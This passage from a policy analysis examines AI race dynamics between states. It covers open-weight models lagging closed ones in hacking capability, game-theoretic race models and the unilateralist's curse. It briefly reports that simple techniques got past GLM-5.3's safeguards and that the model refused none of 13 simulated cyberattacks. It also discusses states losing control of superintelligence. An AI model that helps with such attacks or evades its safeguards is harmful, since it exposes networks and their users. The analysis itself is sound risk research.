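Epoch AI gives two reasons why even six months may understate the gap between open-weight models and the leading companies' models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost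 a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where the models sometimes perform worse.

AISI measured a more specific capability, hacking. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones that suit a technically minded novice to ones for experts with over ten years' experience, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In the one AISI describes in most detail, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours,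 GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, because there were fewer of them and because it could not tell whether a model had stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also had no one defending them. AISI says its results can't be extended to other capabilities. This is a large gap for catastrophe risk, since the lag that matters most might be the one for designing pathogens, and lags in hacking are at best a rough guide to that.

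Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, gives a newer figure. GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking capability, matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened since July. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

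AISI also warned that open-weight developers might not match the unusually large jumps in hacking capability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. By September there was some evidence that they could. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview now existed outside Anthropic's control. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But in Irregular's independent test, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 simulated attacks, which was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

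The total risk can change considerably if a less careful developer takes a few months longer to catch up. Suppose that state A's developers reach a dangerous capability first and guard it well, so that misuse has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. State B's developers then match it and publish the weights, which raises the chance to 1% a month and makes A's precautions irrelevant. The risk over the first year is about 8.1% if B takes four months to catch up and about 5.6% if it takes seven. Halving A's monthly risk would reduce either figure by less than half a percentage point, since nearly all the risk comes after B's release.

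### Why capability and recklessness need separate measures

Ranking states by their models' capability would not show which state was most likely to make a dangerous capability public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that open-weight models have nearly closed the gap in capability but not in safety. It notes that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for their hacking capability but reportedly leaves out open-source ones. Such a framework would cover the most capable developers and miss a slightly less capable one about to publish its weights.

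Tests can establish how capable a model is. To judge how reckless its developer is, an analyst has to look at what the developer does, such as how it tests models before release, whether it publishes the weights and how well its safeguards hold up.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is a mixed case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai itself had warned of the model's hacking skills and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. During that time, Z.ai worked with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with few restrictions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking.

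The delay was a real precaution, but the safeguards on the published model seem weak. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past them most of the time but did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic is a competitor and has an interest in reporting this, but Irregular also found that the model refused none of its 13 attack scenarios, and AISI had met little resistance from GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro.

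All this evidence is about companies, so it has to be translated into a judgement about states. For misuse, a state should be judged by its least careful developer, not by the average. If a state has four careful companies and a fifth that publishes dangerous weights, it is as reckless as the fifth for this purpose.

### How the answer changes as a capability ages

A state's own risk can be split into two factors: the chance that its developers have a dangerous capability, and the chance that they would cause a catastrophe if they had it. The first depends on capability and the second on care. The own risks in the three-state example could come from factors like these:

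| State | Chance of having the capability now | Chance of catastrophe if it has it | Own risk now | Own risk once every state has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 4% | 40% |

While the capability is new, A has the highest own risk, although it is the most careful of the three. Once the capability has spread, C's own risk is four times A's. Under the worst-performer function, the total rises from 10% to 40% even though no state has become more careless. An analyst who measured only each state's own risk, and not the two factors behind it, could not have predicted this.

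This kind of ageing can happen quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Older capabilities also get cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Once a capability runs on a home computer, a state can no longer control it by licensing data centres, and the people who might misuse it could be anywhere.

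The second factor can fall as a capability ages, because defenders get access to it too. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders can prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Open-weight models can also help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, also quoted there, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

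A treaty that fixed shares while the capability was new would place the heaviest duties on A and the lightest on C. If defenders do not keep up, those duties could be the wrong way round within a year or so.

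## Estimating how competition between states raises each other's risk

The three-state example added one percentage point to a state's risk for every active rival. That figure was invented, and there seems to be no published measurement to replace it. Researchers have instead built models of races in which each competitor decides how careful to be based on what it expects the others to do. These models show what the size of the race effect depends on, but they don't provide an estimate of it.

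### A race in which no team is dangerous alone

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. As with leader-determined risk, only the winner's level of safety matters, but here that level depends on its rivals.

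The model also includes a capability weight, μ, and enmity, e. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so the more capable team usually wins when μ is large, and the more reckless one usually wins when μ is small. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. It therefore doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

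Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains ε × se/μ.
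- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n.

At equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain and the loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore

R = 1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. Otherwise every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team wins less often, and so suffers less often from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

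| Number of teams | Risk if μ = 1 and e = 1 | Risk if μ = 1 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

(The derivation assumes at least one rival. A team with nobody to beat has no reason to skip precautions, so its risk is zero whatever μ is.)

In the two-team race at full enmity, each team has a 25% chance of winning safely, but each would have a 50% chance if both took full precautions. Full precautions are not stable, though, because a team that made the first small cut would gain ε and lose only ε/2.

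In this model, each team poses zero risk on its own, so the sum of their individual risks is zero. Yet three teams together produce a risk of 66.7%, all of which comes from their interaction. An inspector who assessed each programme as if the others did not exist would find no risk in any of them.

Marginal contributions don't add up to the total either. With two teams at full enmity, the risk falls by 50 points if either one stops, so the marginal contributions sum to 100 points, twice the total. With three teams, the risk falls by only 16.7 points if one stops, so the marginal contributions sum to 50 points, less than the total. Most of the risk arises once a second team joins, so a state reduces the risk much less by leaving a race with several rivals than by leaving a race with only one.

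### Whether it helps to know how close a rival is

Treaty inspectors would reveal how advanced each state's programme is, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this kind of information can be dangerous. They compared the case above with one in which each team knows only its own capability (private information) and one in which everybody knows everyone's (public information). Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

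| | Nobody knows | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when teams have no information about capability. Under private information, only teams that know they are weak take large risks, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. Under public information, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind. When capability counts for a lot, close races are more common than races among weak teams, so public information is more dangerous. At low enmity and low μ, private information can be the more dangerous of the two, as in the bottom row.

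*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) is more favourable to openness. In its model, public information is less risky than private information except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. States that learn about their rivals may relax if they find they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety if they find they are close.

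Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the same study, trace the disagreement to luck. In the 2013 model, the slightest lead wins for certain. The draft instead makes the probability that team 1 beats team 2

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the teams' scores, m is decisiveness, and the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. The 2013 model is the special case in which m is infinite. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private only when m was above about 6. Below that, cutting corners buys so little that states which know they are far apart mostly stop doing it, while states that know only their own position keep some reason to gamble.

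Complete ignorance was the safest case in the draft, but it is of little use to a treaty because states know something about their own programmes. The practical choice is between private and public information, and it depends on how much capability, rather than luck, would determine who wins an AI race. If progress comes mainly from running known methods on more computing power, the state with more chips has a reliable advantage and m is high. If progress depends on finding the right new algorithm, luck matters more and inspection looks safer.

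The 2013 model also assumes that a losing team can do no harm. The evidence in the previous section makes that doubtful, since a slower developer can still release a dangerous model. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. For two teams that know neither team's capability, with μ = e = 1 and no luck, letting the loser's safety count as much as the winner's raises the risk from 50% to 75% by the draft's formula. The risk rises because each team's precautions matter only half as much if it wins, and if it loses they protect a rival's victory, which at full enmity it dislikes as much as a disaster.

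### When a state that is behind deploys early

A race can be more dangerous when one competitor is ahead than when they are level. The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that learns enough can deploy without risk. Until then, deploying may win the race, fail harmlessly, or cause a disaster for both states.

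A laggard deploys before it understands the technology if it is desperate not to lose and its less advanced technology has a decent chance of ending the race if used immediately. Stafford and colleagues multiply that chance by enmity, which is the harm from losing as a fraction of the harm from a disaster. If the product is above a certain threshold, the laggard deploys early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up because it can then achieve the same performance more safely. If the product is lower, the laggard waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. If the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

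They prove this for a technology that is moderately dangerous at the limit of a state's knowledge and much safer just below it, provided that knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Their numerical results suggest that it holds more widely. Enmity had the most consistent effect of the factors they studied, since more enmity either raised the risk or left it unchanged.

In the three-state example, A's effect on C may therefore not be proportional to A's 50 units of activity. A's progress may discourage C if C's systems are too weak to win anything, but it could make C reckless if C had an untested system that was good enough to use. The size of a race effect depends on the state under pressure as well as the state applying it.

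Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Just above 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above about 20%, there is one in which the leader does too. Lowering the risk of an attempt from slightly above 17% to slightly below it would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

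### Two recent models with opposite conclusions

One might expect states to stop racing if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. The prize in this model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. It is worth V to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other, it costs I to deploy, and it works safely with probability π. If it fails, both states suffer a loss of D. The payoffs are

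first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Being first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80% and D is 1,000. The first state expects to lose 130 and the second 200, so both want to be first. If D doubles, the expected losses rise to 330 and 400, but being first is still better by 70. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region", in which states deploy although they expect to be worse off. With the original D, the region covers every prize worth between 12.5 and 262.5. A larger D raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged.

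A state has more reason to race if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of being first rises from 70 to 170. This extra incentive grows with D, so the states most afraid of a catastrophe could be the most eager to race. Two rivals can each believe that their own system is safer, though at most one of them can be right.

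Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, conclude that a severe enough catastrophe can make it rational to stop. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with 15% probability, and a state that wins after pausing causes none. Let C be the cost of a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the paper's scale), the formulas in the appendix give these results:

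| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Best choice for each state | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does | Preemption |
| From 1.6 to 8.9 | Do the same as the other | Trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does | Safe Harmony |

The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. If the frontrunner would win an even contest 88% of the time and C is 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. The laggard then wins about 38% of the time, and the total risk is 5.7%. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing attractive sooner, and doubling that uncertainty lowers the two limits in the table from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

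The two papers disagree because they model different choices. In Tan's comparison a state can only be first or second, so somebody always deploys, and the risk is the same whoever it is. Both states in the example would prefer that nobody deployed, which would give them a payoff of zero, but neither expects the other to hold back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states can pause, and a state that pauses can still win later and safely. Its caution therefore reduces the risk even when its rival is racing, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when the state compares its choices.

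Tan says his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon on the decision to start a race. In their work, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of being first. On that reading, both conclusions could be right at different times. A government would still need evidence that its rival will deploy regardless before relying on the cancellation.

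Neither paper measures the race effect. The 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model is an assumption, and because pausing carries no risk in the model, all 15 points are due to racing. Roussel and colleagues base the figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes of this severity. Those opinions about how advanced AI will turn out don't isolate how much of the danger would disappear if states stopped racing.

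### A trust problem or an overrated prize

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed that others would. Many people who favour racing think instead that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that the assumptions behind this view undermine it. The case for racing requires superintelligence strong enough to defeat a nuclear power, and a state that lost control of such a system would face the same threat itself. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system might become too powerful for a democracy to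 restrain. The remedy for a trust dilemma is a way to verify that nobody is racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the prize may be smaller than it looks. A decisive advantage might require a lead of many steps in capability, and rivals could prevent it by stealing the model or sabotaging data centres. They show the effect on a state's choices with rough payoffs, of which only the order matters:

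| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | After their corrections |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With the corrected numbers, it is not strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because a state that races does just as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Their conclusion fully holds only if cooperation has some further benefit, which they think exists, that makes mutual restraint strictly better than racing alone.

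Defenders of racing can also reply that an overrated prize can still cause a race if governments believe in it, and that the argument gives little help to a state that is certain its rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what such a state should do, but they answer that this certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes rivals more likely to race by convincing them that they have to. Tan argues that verification may calm a race if inspectors show that a rival is far behind, but that a state may rush to deploy first if it learns that its rival is about to finish. He suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits, since equal shares would remove the advantage of being first.

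Competition can also cause a catastrophe without anyone cutting corners. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could break a country's nuclear deterrent, rivals of the state building it might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. This danger would not arise if only one state had a programme and the others did not feel threatened, so almost none of it is counted in any state's own risk.

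### What leaders say about racing

If fear of foreign rivals drives AI development, we would expect leaders to say so, and many do. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. According to Tan, Amodei has also argued that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

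Opponents of a slowdown also point to rivals. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it was safe to build. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by pointing out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. It said that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage.

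Statements like these are weak evidence that competition between states affects developers' decisions, and better evidence of which arguments leaders expect to persuade people. OpenAI has cited the race with China in arguing against copyright rules that would cost it money, and it would have a reason to make that argument even if China didn't affect its decisions. It might build the same systems at the same speed for profit, or to beat another American company.

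States may also misjudge their rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed that China was racing toward AGI. If that finding was right, part of the American effort was a response to a race that China had not joined.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes founded afterwards. But none of the government actions they list required anyone to slow down, so governments may be more worried without being worried enough to change what they do.

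### How an analyst could estimate a race effect

A rival's effect on a state's risk is the difference between that risk when the rival is active and when it is not. Nobody can observe both cases, so an analyst would have to estimate the difference by combining several imperfect methods.

One way to estimate this effect is to look at what developers do when a foreign rival makes a sudden advance. If American companies usually test a new model for ten weeks, but test for only six after a strong Chinese release, the release may have shortened testing by four weeks. The analyst would need to check that testing hadn't become more efficient and that the new models weren't easier to test. Comparing foreign releases with domestic ones would also help, because a company that cuts testing just as much after a domestic rival's release is not responding to another state in particular.

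Domestic competition could account for a large part of the total risk. Suppose state A has three companies and state B has two. In the 2013 model with μ = e = 1 and no information, the risk with all five is 80%. If B's companies stopped, the risk would still be 66.7%, because A's companies would still be racing each other. This treats domestic and foreign rivals as equally hostile, which probably understates the foreign effect. Evidence that companies cut corners under pressure does not show that the pressure comes from foreign states. Tan, for example, cites OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband a team working on the control of superintelligence as a sign of the international race. But the researchers who resigned from leading companies that year complained about commercial deadlines, which American competitors could have caused.

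Policies that slow one competitor can serve as rough experiments, although they often change more than one thing. In 2022 the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. If American developers had then become more careful, the change might have shown how much Chinese competition had been affecting them. But the restrictions may also have increased enmity, and Stafford and colleagues describe heavy Chinese investment in domestic chip production over the same period. An analyst who ignored these reactions would misjudge the effect of slowing China.

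Even a perfect measurement of lost testing time would still have to be converted into a probability. To do this, the analyst could ask experts for paired estimates, such as the chance that A's programme causes a catastrophe in the next ten years if B's programme continues, and the chance if B's programme closes. Three states require six such comparisons, one for each state's effect on each of the others. The answers would be uncertain, but they would estimate the effect of racing directly, whereas the 15% figure relied on a general opinion about AI. The analyst could then check the estimates against the models. For instance, an estimate in which greater hostility made everyone safer would need a special explanation.

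### Charging the state that provokes or the state that responds

Suppose that the experts agree on the following figures for the three-state example. A's development raises B's risk by 3 percentage points and C's by 2. B's development raises A's risk by 1 point, and C has no effect on the others. The own risks still sum to 20%, the race effects add 6 points, and the total is 26%. Those 6 points can go to the states that caused the pressure, to the states that gave in to it, or half to each:

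| State | Own risk | Race effects charged to the responder | Race effects charged to the provoker | Race effects split evenly | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11 points | 15 points | 13 points | 16 points |
| B | 6% | 9 points | 7 points | 8 points | 10 points |
| C | 4% | 6 points | 4 points | 5 points | 6 points |
| Total | 20% | 26 points | 26 points | 26 points | 32 points |

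The marginal contributions exceed the total because they count every race effect twice. The 3 points between A and B would disappear if A stopped provoking or if B closed its programme, so both states' marginal contributions include them. (The even split is also what Shapley shares give when all the race effects are between pairs of states.)

The argument for assigning the added risk to the responder, B, is that it chose to skip the precautions. B's government could have told its laboratories to finish their tests whatever A was doing. If B could assign that risk to A, it would have less reason to be careful, and every state would have a reason to describe its own recklessness as a reaction. Inspectors can also see that a laboratory has shortened its tests, but they have to infer why. Tan's proposed liability similarly falls on the state that deploys a system without a safety certificate.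 To match the harm to both states, the liability would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one of them, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe.

A state that races ahead can foresee how its rivals will respond, and may be able to reassure them with little effort. It can also add to the pressure without training any models. Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman think that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. If all the added risk is attributed to the states that respond, a leader can frighten its rivals into recklessness without increasing its own share. However, a leader can also provoke its rivals just by being good at research, and attributing the risk from their fear to the leader would penalise success even if its own programme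 were very safe.

In practice the roles are hard to separate, because each state responds to what it thinks the other is about to do, and each can name an earlier provocation. An even split is a sensible default because it doesn't require negotiators to settle who started the race, though they could depart from it where the evidence is clear. For example, suppose inspections would have shown that A's programme was less advanced than B feared. More of the 3 points should go to B if it turned down an offer of those inspections, or to A if it refused to allow them.

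## Allowing for many states deciding separately: the unilateralist's curse

Developers in a race take risks because they are afraid of losing. But states can also take harmful actions too often when none of them is competing and each wants only what is best for the world, if any one of them can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose several states each have an AI model that might help people design pathogens, and each must decide whether to let its developers publish the weights. One release would expose everyone, so if it would do more harm than good, the world is safe only if every state recognizes this.

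Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, so it releases the particles and cools the planet. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 so he could hunt them. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

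### From one state's mistake to the group's

Let V be the true value of a project to the world, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of N states estimates V and launches the project if its estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors, which are independent of each other and as likely to be too high as too low. When V is negative, a state launches by mistake if its error is greater than −V. If F(d) is the probability that an error is below d, the chance of this is

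p = 1 − F(−V)

All N states hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them launches the harmful project is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the formula for independent risks, with p replacing each state's own risk. It applies even if no state is reckless or malicious, because p can come entirely from honest mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a project worth −1. A state then launches only if it overestimates the project's value by more than one standard deviation, which has a probability of 15.9%.

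| Number of states | Chance that at least one launches | Added by the last state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9 points |
| 2 | 29.2% | 13.3 points |
| 3 | 40.4% | 11.2 points |
| 4 | 49.9% | 9.4 points |
| 5 | 57.8% | 7.9 points |
| 20 | 96.8% | 0.6 points |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with four agents. By the formula it falls just short with four and passes 50% with the fifth.)

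Each state adds less risk than the one before because its mistake matters only if all the others have held back. With five states, the other four all hold back 50.1% of the time, so removing any one state lowers the total risk by 7.9 points, about half of that state's own risk. These five reductions sum to 39.7 points, well below the total risk of 57.8%.

The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse. As a group grows, the average of its independent estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further from it. The most optimistic of five states overestimates by 1.16 on average, so a project worth −1 usually looks worthwhile to at least one of them.

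The curse is much weaker for projects that are obviously terrible. With the same errors, the chance that at least one of five states would launch a project worth −3 is only 0.7%. This probability depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors, so if the errors were also three times as large, it would return to 57.8%. For AI, this means the curse applies mainly where experts disagree widely about whether a system is safe.

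### Three ways of holding back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that anyone who can act alone and wants to serve the common good should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways of following it.

In collective deliberation, the states share their data and reasoning before they decide. This can't always work, because a state that has learned how a model could help terrorists may be unwilling to share the details, and well-informed people often still disagree.

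Under what Bostrom and colleagues call meta-rationality, each state corrects its own estimate for the possibility that it is the most optimistic, as a sensible bidder offers less than its estimate of an item's value. A simple version is to act only when the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the projects' true values also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two states and 1 for four. A state deciding alone would act on any estimate above zero. With four states and a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody launches a project worth −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%, while the chance that somebody launches a project worth +1 falls only from 99.9% to 93.8%.

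Moral deference changes who decides but lets each state keep its own beliefs, as in its slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because one person is as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it. More practical rules are to obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine such a vote and follow the likely result. If five states voted on the project worth −1, a majority would approve it only 3.1% of the time. American microbiologists deferred to the group in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar agreed guidelines the next year.

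National law is not enough between states. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the decision passes to whichever government is most optimistic.

### Whether sensible states would already allow for this

The formula assumes that each state acts on its own judgement alone. A more thoughtful state would notice that its decision matters only if nobody else launches the project. Suppose there are five states, each judges correctly 75% of the time, and good and harmful projects are equally common. One state thinks the project is good. If the other four follow their own judgement and hold back, they must all think it is harmful. One favourable opinion cancels one unfavourable one, leaving three against. The chance that the project is good is then 1 in 28, so the state should hold back despite its own opinion.

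But if every state reasons this way, none ever launches, and the others' restraint is no longer evidence of what they think. Each state could then trust its own judgement again, so the reasoning is circular. In 1998, Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out the equilibrium of this kind of reasoning for juries. Applied here, it implies that a state that thinks the project is good should launch it only some of the time. If there are 15 states, each 75% accurate, and they consider a harmful launch as bad as a missed opportunity, that state should launch about 15% of the time.

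Those 15 states would launch a harmful project 43% of the time, compared with 98.7% if each simply followed its own judgement. Adding more states would leave the figure at about 42%, which corrects the claim that disaster becomes certain as the number of actors grows. But 43% is a high failure rate, and the same states would also miss 18% of good projects. A majority vote among them would be wrong only 1.7% of the time in either direction.

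Bostrom and colleagues accept that rational actors could manage the curse but doubt that real ones would. The calculation requires a state to know roughly how many others could act, which is hard if some programmes are secret, and to express a project's costs and benefits as one number. Firms seem to allow for the winner's curse when they bid in federal auctions, but they can learn from overpaying. A state might not get a second chance after releasing a dangerous model.

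### What conformity might have prevented

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better.

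*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, gives this concession much more weight. It adds people such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis to the list of those who did good by acting alone. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of improving on existing methods already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. It holds that where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and altruists acting alone are a minor factor.

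Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggest that a wider vote, including people without access to the documents, might have supported Ellsberg. Their best reply is that the curse can be real even if its effects have been good so far, because if people were generally too timid, a bias towards action would have brought them closer to the right amount of action.

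Voting also gives better results in the simple model. For the five states above, it lowers the chance of launching a project worth −1 by about 55 percentage points and the chance of launching one worth +1 by only 3. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that past inventors mostly changed when a technology arrived, whereas some inventions might now permanently decide humanity's future. That is a good reason to give less weight to the historical record when a release could lead to a catastrophe. It doesn't justify conformity about every AI model, since releases can also protect people, as when Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself.

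### When states make the same mistakes

States' errors about AI would not be independent, because their officials read many of the same papers and rely on the same few testing organisations. If the errors were identical, all the states would launch or none would, and the probability of a launch would stay at 15.9% however many states there were. If half of the variance in the errors came from shared sources, at least one of five states would launch the project worth −1 about 41% of the time, roughly the same as for three states with independent errors.

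A majority vote is less useful, however, when voters share the same errors. Another comment on the LessWrong post describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru, so a vote would count one opinion many times. Similarly, if all five states trusted the same flawed safety test, they could unanimously approve a dangerous release. The commenter advises groups to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that each member forms its own view but important decisions draw on all of those views. For a treaty, this would mean paying for several independent evaluations of a model and sharing the results only after every evaluation was finished.

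### When one state blocks a good agreement

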